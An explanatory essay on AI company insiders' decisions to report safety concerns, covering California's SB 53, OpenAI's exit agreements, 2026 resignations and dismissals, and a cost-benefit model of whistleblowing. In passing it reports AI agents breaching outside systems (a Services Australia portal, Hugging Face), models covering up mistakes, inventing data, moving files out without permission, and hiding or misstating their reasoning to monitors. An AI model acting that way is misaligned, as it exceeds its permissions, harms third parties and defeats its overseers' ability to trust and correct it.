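# Why AI employees report unsafe development or stay silent, and whether compelling information reduces voluntary reports

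## What do AI insiders know that overseers do not?

People who work for artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes learn of practices at work that they consider unsafe. They can raise the matter with their employer, report it to a public authority, go to the press, or keep quiet. Authorities care what they choose because much of what happens inside an AI company can't be detected from outside. Authorities can also demand information from companies and individuals under threat of a penalty. Whether such demands discourage people from volunteering what they know is a new question in AI, though it has long been asked in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

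The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to analysing experiments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of such a company's work. Evaluators are included because developers let some outside specialists test models before release, which gives them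 such knowledge.

### What an insider can see

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test their models for, which results would worry them, and what they would then do. Microsoft's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, is fairly typical. The company tracks whether its models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act with advanced autonomy, and it promises to publish information about the relevant evaluations while protecting commercially sensitive details. Anyone can read these commitments, but only the people who run the tests or read the results know whether the company completed a given test or cut it short to meet a launch date.

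Insiders also know more about security. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, has the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, noted that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers had adopted several of the recommended protections, among them access controls and systems for detecting threats from their own staff. An engineer with an account on the company's network would know within about a week whether the company had them.

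Insiders may also know more than overseers about security incidents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into that many cases involving the companies' models. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, from Tom's Hardware, explained that the number includes failed attempts and that some cases arose in tests resembling those in which companies deliberately push a model to misbehave. The number is therefore decent evidence of how much goes on out of sight, but weak evidence that anybody concealed anything. The Tom's Hardware article also describes a clearer case, in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that delivers that country's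 health and social payments. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. Judging that delay requires knowing how early OpenAI's own staff understood what had happened, which an insider might know but an outsider has to rely on the company to disclose.

An insider may also notice that the company tells an authority one thing while its own researchers have found another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the oil company ExxonMobil, whose scientists modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Without the internal research, outsiders could not show that the company knew better.

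### Why outsiders cannot see it

Companies publish rather little. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. Developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. These scores are two years old and predate SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But the developers write these summaries themselves and may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

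The duty to publish also depends on release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that the company keeps for its own use triggers no public report. Large developers periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the office keeps confidential. This gap may prove large. Mills (November 2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies were debating whether to stop releasing the best models. Her more than two dozen sources are anonymous, so "far more powerful" is hard to check, though both companies have publicized mathematical results from unreleased models. If the best models stay internal, customers,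 journalists and academics will not be able to test them.

Outside testing is still limited. Government testers see a developer's internal systems only if the developer agrees (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*). Independent researchers can usually use the public models, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2018) puts much of the blame on intellectual property law, which lets companies keep crucial information secret. She suggests whistleblowing as a remedy, arguing that it has worked in other settings where one side held the information.

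Insiders' knowledge has limits. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build, and so want many more outside testers. Some employees told Mills that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give their monitors a false account of it. If so, even the staff know only part of what these models are doing. Employees are much better placed than regulators to detect risks, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders. This seems right about what the company did, when, and who knew. But a good outside evaluator with proper access might judge how dangerous a model is as well as the staff can, or better.

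### How the information reaches an authority

The authority can get the information in three ways: the company volunteers it, an insider volunteers it, or the authority compels it. A report is voluntary if the company or person making it had no legal obligation to do so.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by its models. The models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). Company self-reports like this take the authority little work and come from whoever holds the fullest records. But the company chooses which cases to disclose, so the authority does not know how many others there were. To encourage more reports, some regulators offer leniency, a reduced penalty for an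 offender who reports its own offence.

Bommasani and colleagues write that most shared information about AI developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal requirement, and that employees disclose it only in exceptional circumstances. An employee's disclosure is internal if it goes to someone in the company, external if it goes to an authority, and public if it goes to the press or the public. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Retaliation is any disadvantage the employer imposes because someone reported, from dismissal to the loss of equity.

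Most of the evidence that these rare reports are valuable comes from other industries. Ganz and Koch, citing Katyal, say that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Those figures cover only fraud, where the losses may eventually be counted, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled notable whistleblowers from public lists. At least 90% had worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. Half went first to someone inside the organisation. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. The sample is small and consists of famous people whose reports succeeded, so it shows what kind of person made a well-known report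 but very little about how many others knew the same facts and said nothing.

Compelled disclosure is information that a person or company must give under a law, an order or a subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony), or face a penalty. Compelled testimony is compelled disclosure in the form of a person's answers to questions. A witness who fears prosecution may receive use immunity, a guarantee that prosecutors will not use the compelled answers, or evidence derived from them, against that witness. A duty to report is an ongoing requirement to report certain events without being asked. For example, SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

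Compulsion reaches people who would never have come forward, but unless a standing duty covers the matter, the authority has to know roughly what to ask for. Before it orders a company to hand over every record of a particular test, someone must give it a reason to wonder about that test, and that person is often an insider. Compulsion and voluntary reporting can also overlap, since a willing witness may welcome a subpoena as legal cover for speaking. Lawyers call this a friendly subpoena.

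### Warnings and reports of fact

Much of what AI employees have said in public would not help an investigator much. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City lawmakers in October 2026 that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). This is a general warning, a judgement about where the industry or the technology is heading. A report of specific facts describes an event that someone else can verify, including roughly when it happened, what the company did or failed to do, and which records show it.

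Many statements fall between the two. David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, argued in an essay on leaving the company that it fixes problems only after they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* lists incidents he cited, including a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. The incidents are specific but were already public. The employees who told Mills about models that deceive their monitors were making a factual claim, but an investigator would still need to ask which model, in which test, and who has the logs.

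A warning can be correct and more important than any single violation, and it may well persuade a legislature to act. But it cannot give an authority facts to check against the company's records, and compelling information might increase or reduce the supply of those facts.

### An engineer and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer earns $557,000 a year, about half of it in equity. The company's published framework commits it to running a certain safety test before it releases a model. The engineer learns that the company released a model without running the test.

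The case is invented. The salary comes from Ganz and Koch's July 2026 guide, which cites self-reported data putting median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000. Equity makes up 44% to 57% of that, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. These figures are rough because they depend on who chooses to report. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which dipped below the offering price in November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

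The engineer can report a specific written promise, model, release date and missing result. The engineer may not know, for instance, whether another team ran an equivalent test, or whether a senior manager approved an exception for a good reason. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. But SB 53, which California enacted that September, requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the skipped test could now be a violation.

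The authority will probably never hear of it unless the company admits it, the engineer reports it, or the authority questions the engineer under oath. Political interest in hearing from such people is growing. After the November article, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" (quoted in IBTimes UK). He did not say whether they should be invited or subpoenaed.

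The choice between compelling information and relying on voluntary reports matters if one affects the other. An authority that relies more on compulsion might receive fewer voluntary reports. This could happen through a chilling effect, in which fear of the consequences reduces lawful speech or reporting, or through crowding out, in which adding payment or compulsion weakens a moral motive. Voluntary reports might also increase, if people who wanted to talk were only waiting for legal cover. A fall in voluntary reports would do little harm if compulsion brought in the same facts anyway, but a good deal of harm if the authority had been relying on those reports to learn which questions to ask.

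## How have AI employees come forward so far?

Most AI employees known to have raised concerns spoke out when they left their companies or spoke anonymously to journalists. Few are known to have reported to an authority, but the true number is probably higher because confidential reports to regulators don't normally become public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

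Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left. He announced his resignation on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024 and mentioned the agreement in a comment there in May. His equity was worth roughly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company and wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him.

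Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Over 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have said publicly that the company released them. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. A co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce them.

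By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo lost no equity in the end, though he had good reason to expect to when he refused. He also revealed a specific fact that an investigator could have verified by checking the agreements and the signatures on them. It had stayed hidden because the people who knew about it had promised silence to keep their equity, and an authority would probably not have known to ask for it.

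### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to a regulator

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism;
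- create anonymous processes for reporting concerns;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks.

The last request applied only "after other processes have failed", in the words that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. This is fair, but the letter may have been vague either because confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from disclosing risks, as they said, or because they had little to disclose. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, and it pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Google did not comment.

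That August, Kokotajlo gave slightly more detail. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond. In December 2025, four people told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, which partly supports his account. At least two researchers had quit.

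In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. The SEC has not announced any action, but five senators wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns.

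OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October. The policy prohibits retaliation and tells staff they may report to government agencies. But concerns raised inside the company go through its legal team, and Transformer points out that the same team would have to defend the company against them. AIWI believes the affair also influenced later legislation, including SB 53.

The named signatories seem to have done reasonably well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders, who testified to the US Senate in September 2024, now works at Anthropic, as does Daniel Ziegler, who helped organise the letter. They have rare skills and work in a field where many employers share their worries, so their careers may be weak evidence of what would happen to a less sought-after employee.

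Former OpenAI employees have openly approached at least one other authority. Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that they wrote to the state's attorney general about the company's move towards for-profit status, which they considered a "palpable threat" to its non-profit mission. The company could hardly have concealed this change in corporate structure, so the attorney general learned their judgement of the move more than any hidden fact.

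### What AIWI's collection contains

AIWI has published 22 cases, 6 involving named whistleblowers and 16 involving anonymous ones. It started with more than 70 publicly known cases and chose those that concerned AI safety or the frontier companies. It worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not ask the companies to confirm anything.

Some of the named cases have little to do with frontier AI. Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook documents about the harms of its social media products, Jack Poulson objected to a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over research on the risks of language models is more relevant, as is the case of Shane Jones, who found that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He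 then took his concerns to the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency.

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, which announced the collection, stated that the six had tried internal channels first. Its case list supports this for only four of them and records that Haugen and Kokotajlo went straight to outsiders. The personal consequences varied widely. Google pushed Gebru out, while Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

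AIWI found that all six cases had some impact on the company, though it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact. Like Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, these cases are known partly because they succeeded, so an employee can infer almost nothing from their success rate about whether a new report would work.

The sixteen anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, though its summary counts one fewer for both OpenAI and xAI. AIWI notes that anonymous disclosures in this year outnumbered the named ones it had documented over nearly a decade. Perhaps a dozen of the sixteen are mainly reports by people who worked in AI companies. Among the others, one came from a former Pentagon contracting official, and another relied on people who knew about a US government cost-cutting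 programme. A third, about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, came largely from leaders of the non-profits that received them.

Several of these cases are much more specific than the Right to Warn letter. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said it had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account. This is the public case closest to that of the engineer who learns of a skipped test. It led to questions from Congress, but AIWI does not record that OpenAI lengthened its testing as a result.

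An anonymous Meta employee had a clearer effect in August 2025, when Reuters reported on a 200-page internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. The attorneys general of 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

The next month, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users were asking Grok, the company's chatbot, for child sexual abuse material, and that Grok had sometimes produced it. xAI had made no reports in 2024 to the US clearing house for such material. AIWI credits these workers with triggering criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. A separate scandal over Grok's fake images broke that December, so it's difficult to know how much the workers' account contributed to the investigations.

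In the Meta and xAI cases, outsiders could check what they heard. Meta had to confirm or deny a document, and the clearing house could count xAI's reports. The sources on OpenAI's testing described a practice that only OpenAI could fully document, which may partly explain why their account had less effect.

Anonymity has limits. In one of the sixteen cases, OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

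### Public resignations and warnings in 2026

Resigning with a public statement was already an established way to come forward. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The second complaint could at least be checked against the company's records of who uses its computers.

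Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He posted that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", but disclosed no new incident. His colleagues had been saying similar things privately. One of them wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Others soon spoke out while still employed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele at OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind said he feared that AI would kill everyone.

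Both companies' chief executives responded within the week. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. A general warning can therefore have a large effect, but this one followed a report of specific facts. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR had investigated with OpenAI's permission. Coxon said that METR's findings were "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Without METR's investigation, he might have resigned later or with less effect.

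David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October and also drew on known incidents, wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human mistake could not cause a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for this but that OpenAI's pace made it nearly impossible. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

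In November, Mills reported anonymous insiders' accounts of deceptive models. Some of these insiders argued that companies should stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security and might hold back again "even when it costs us".

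Two days later, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months before, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had at first doubted whether it should work on making AI more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable. He worried that employees who believe their company is the most responsible one will excuse almost anything that keeps it ahead. In early December, Amodei announced several measures to slow development of Anthropic's next models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), though nothing suggests that the letter caused this.

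Some employees have acted together. Over the summer, staff at major developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development until safety research could keep up. In September, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about what leverage that gave them. The letter argued for caution, but the Coalition's aim would eventually require facts about whether companies had kept their commitments.

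### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers who received the heaviest known penalty of 2026 had mainly raised their concerns inside OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were worried about new model designs that would be harder to monitor because they would write out less of their reasoning. Balesni raised this in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and discussed a proposal against such designs with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Korbak worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and objected internally that METR would get too little access.

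On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff suspected that the three safety researchers had passed information to Greenblatt. The staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages on the Signal app. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

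OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three deny leaking anything, as does Greenblatt. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself.

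Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak, differed between employees, and were delivered in simultaneous meetings. This is suspicious, but a single leak inquiry could also uncover different violations by different people. OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle whether this was retaliation. The company faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

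In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But colleagues could reasonably be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because they don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

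OpenAI says it will keep working with outside safety organisations, and it has run a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's and has told its own employees to share information with them, but not about model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. Under that arrangement, an Anthropic employee worried about the kind of design that troubled the three OpenAI researchers couldn't raise its details with METR.

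## What does an employee weigh before reporting?

An employee who has seen colleagues dismissed after a dispute about safety has good reason to think carefully before reporting anything. A simple rule sets out what there is to think about. It makes sense to report if:

(chance that someone acts × value the employee places on that action) + reward > (chance of retaliation × loss) + other costs

In symbols, this is p × V + R > q × L + C. V is the most the employee would give up, in money or lost income, to have an authority step in and the company fix the problem. It is larger for someone who thinks a skipped safety test might have prevented a disaster than for someone who thinks the test was a formality. R is currently zero for most AI safety reports. If an authority pays only for reports that lead to a penalty, R is also multiplied by the chance of success. C covers everything else, such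 as legal fees, stress and lost friendships.

Hardly anyone does this sum explicitly, but it helps to show which changes would make the most difference.

### The engineer's calculation

The engineer who learns of a skipped test earns about $557,000 a year. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 60% and retaliation would cost a year's pay. The expected loss is 0.6 × $557,000, or about $334,000. Ignoring rewards and other losses, the engineer should report only if V is greater than $334,000 divided by the chance that someone acts.

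V has to exceed $6.7 million if that chance is 5%, but only $668,000 if it is 50%. An engineer who would give up $2 million to see the problem fixed should therefore keep quiet at 5%, where the report is worth $100,000, and speak up at 50%, where it is worth $1 million. For this engineer, reporting becomes worthwhile when the chance exceeds about 17%.

| Chance that someone acts | V needed, with a 60% chance of losing a year's pay | V needed, with a 25% chance |
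|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.7 million | $2.8 million |
| 10% | $3.3 million | $1.4 million |
| 25% | $1.3 million | $560,000 |
| 50% | $670,000 | $280,000 |

The 60% is close to the share of whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who suffered retaliation, which includes harassment. Only 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed, so the right-hand column may be more realistic for job loss.

Doubling the chance that a report leads to action helps as much as halving the chance of retaliation. But there may be more room to improve the chance of action. To match a rise from 5% to 50% in that chance, legal protection would have to cut the chance of retaliation from 60% to 6%.

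The rule has at least two faults. It treats a 60% chance of losing $557,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $334,000, but most people would mind the gamble more, especially if, like Kokotajlo, they had most of their wealth in the company's shares. It also assumes that people report only to get results. Some would report even if they were sure nobody would act, because they couldn't bear to stay silent. The rule can account for this by subtracting from C how much they would mind staying silent.

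### Will anyone act?

A report leads to action only if the engineer is right about the test, the authority has the power and staff to investigate, and the investigators reject the company's explanation. If the engineer thinks each condition has a 50% chance of being met, multiplying the three gives a 12.5% chance of action.

Doubt about whether the danger is real is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting in AI than in most industries. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows it is fraud, but a researcher who thinks a model is deceiving its monitors may be relying on a test result that equally competent colleagues read differently. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that uncertainty over what counts as a real safety concern adds to the risks of coming forward. One of the groups behind their paper, OAISIS (since renamed AIWI),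 runs a service called Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously ask experts to assess a concern without revealing sensitive information. Beri and Baker want a government whistleblower office to offer similar advice. Such advice seems a cheap way to give employees with well-founded concerns more confidence and spare the others a pointless risk.

Employees may also doubt that their own company would listen. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. AIWI gives no numbers, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. In the summer of 2025, five of the six companies AIWI looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders could not easily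 check whether the distrust was justified.

Authorities can also fail to act on a report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. They also cite criticism that a team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sift so many tips. The chance that a good tip leads to action must be much higher than 47 in 24,980, because many tips are useless. But an AI office that received thousands of general warnings might easily overlook the engineer's report of a specific test.

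### What the employee could lose

**Equity.** Companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Fortune (2026) reported that salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start above $200,000, plus equity. A dismissed engineer could probably replace the salary fairly quickly, but might never recover shares granted when the company was worth much less. Since about half the engineer's pay is equity, losing two years of unvested shares would cost between $490,000 and $634,000, before any rise in the share price.

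A dismissed employee might recover some of this loss by joining a competitor. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million as a sign of how lucrative a career a whistleblower may be giving up. Such offers could equally mean that the most sought-after researchers have little to fear from dismissal. They might lose almost nothing, while someone easier to replace might lose several years' pay.

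**Visas.** A foreign engineer on an employer-sponsored US visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, obtain another status or leave the country. This can also put a partner's job and a child's schooling at risk. If the engineer would pay another year's salary to avoid this, the expected loss doubles to $668,000. Beri and Baker suggest granting international whistleblowers S visas, which the US gives to certain informants and witnesses. Their suggestion is mainly meant for people who report violations abroad, such as chip smuggling, but an engineer already working in California would need some assurance that they could stay.

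**Reputation.** Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their staff know one another. A reputation for leaking could follow the engineer to almost every employer that pays this well. Even without a formal blacklist, a hiring manager can choose someone else. Retaliation by the current employer may be just as hard to prove. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Still, the Right to Warn signatories' later jobs show that people who speak out can still find work.

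**Influence.** Many safety researchers joined these companies to make AI safer, and they may think they can do more good by staying. Platformer described a pattern in which companies gradually defund the teams that worry about harm, then eliminate them in reorganisations once their members speak out. A researcher who expects this might reasonably keep quiet about a minor violation to retain a say over a major one. But keeping quiet also protects the researcher's salary, and even an honest person may find it hard to tell whether they are doing it for the influence or the money.

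### Waiting for a colleague

Ten people might know about the skipped test, and each might prefer that one of the others report it. The engineer therefore weighs how much an extra report would add. Suppose the authority acts on half the reports it gets, and there is a 50% chance that a colleague will report anyway. The chance of action is 25% if the engineer keeps quiet and 50% if the engineer reports, assuming that a second report adds nothing. The engineer's report adds 25 percentage points instead of 50, so the value the engineer must place on action to justify reporting doubles from $668,000 to $1.3 million.

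Game theorists call this situation a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know about the violation, each values a report at b (after allowing for the chance that nobody acts on it), and reporting costs c, which is less than b. Someone who reports gains b − c. If each of the others stays silent with probability s, someone who waits gains b × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium these gains are equal, so sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the probability that nobody reports is c/b raised to the power n/(n − 1). This probability rises with the number of witnesses. If c is $334,000 and b is $500,000, it is about 45% with two witnesses and 64% with ten.

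The model makes two doubtful assumptions, that later reports add nothing to the first and that reporting harms each person equally whether or not others report. A second report corroborates the first, and a company will find it harder to punish several people than one. Wilson and colleagues argue that whistleblowers at Boeing could not give a full account of the company's failings because they did not know about each other. Ten more employees came forward after a second Boeing whistleblower died.

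Something similar happened after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Employees of several AI companies organised in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged senior executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But repeating an opinion that hundreds of colleagues hold is fairly safe. The engineer who reports a skipped test has much less protection if only ten people know about it, because the company then has few suspects.

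### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker offer the most detailed evidence on these considerations, but their cases run from 1978 to 2020 and so predate almost all of frontier AI. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

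Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and considered what each person stood to gain. Where the evidence was thin, they marked the answer as unclear. The percentages below are therefore ranges, from the figure if every unclear case is a "no" to the figure if every one is a "yes".

| Factor | Cases where present | Unclear cases | Range |
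|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 10 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Financial motive | 8 | 0 | 27% |
| Deterred by social cost | 14 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 13 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Deterred by legal consequences | 5 | 13 | 17–60% |

None of the 30 clearly lacked a moral motive, but only two clearly had no other motive. Money looks less important, though only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. Doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation. Among cases with a clear answer, doubt was present in 12 of 17 and fear of retaliation in 13 of 18. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a low chance of action is enough to keep someone quiet.

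The fear was often justified. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment, and 13% to 23% received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though 17% to 30% saw their careers improve.

At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half began inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to outsiders. Starting inside may be more common elsewhere, since three-quarters of SEC award recipients first tried to solve the problem within their organisation, according to AIWI. An employer therefore often learns who is unhappy before any authority does, which makes later retaliation easier.

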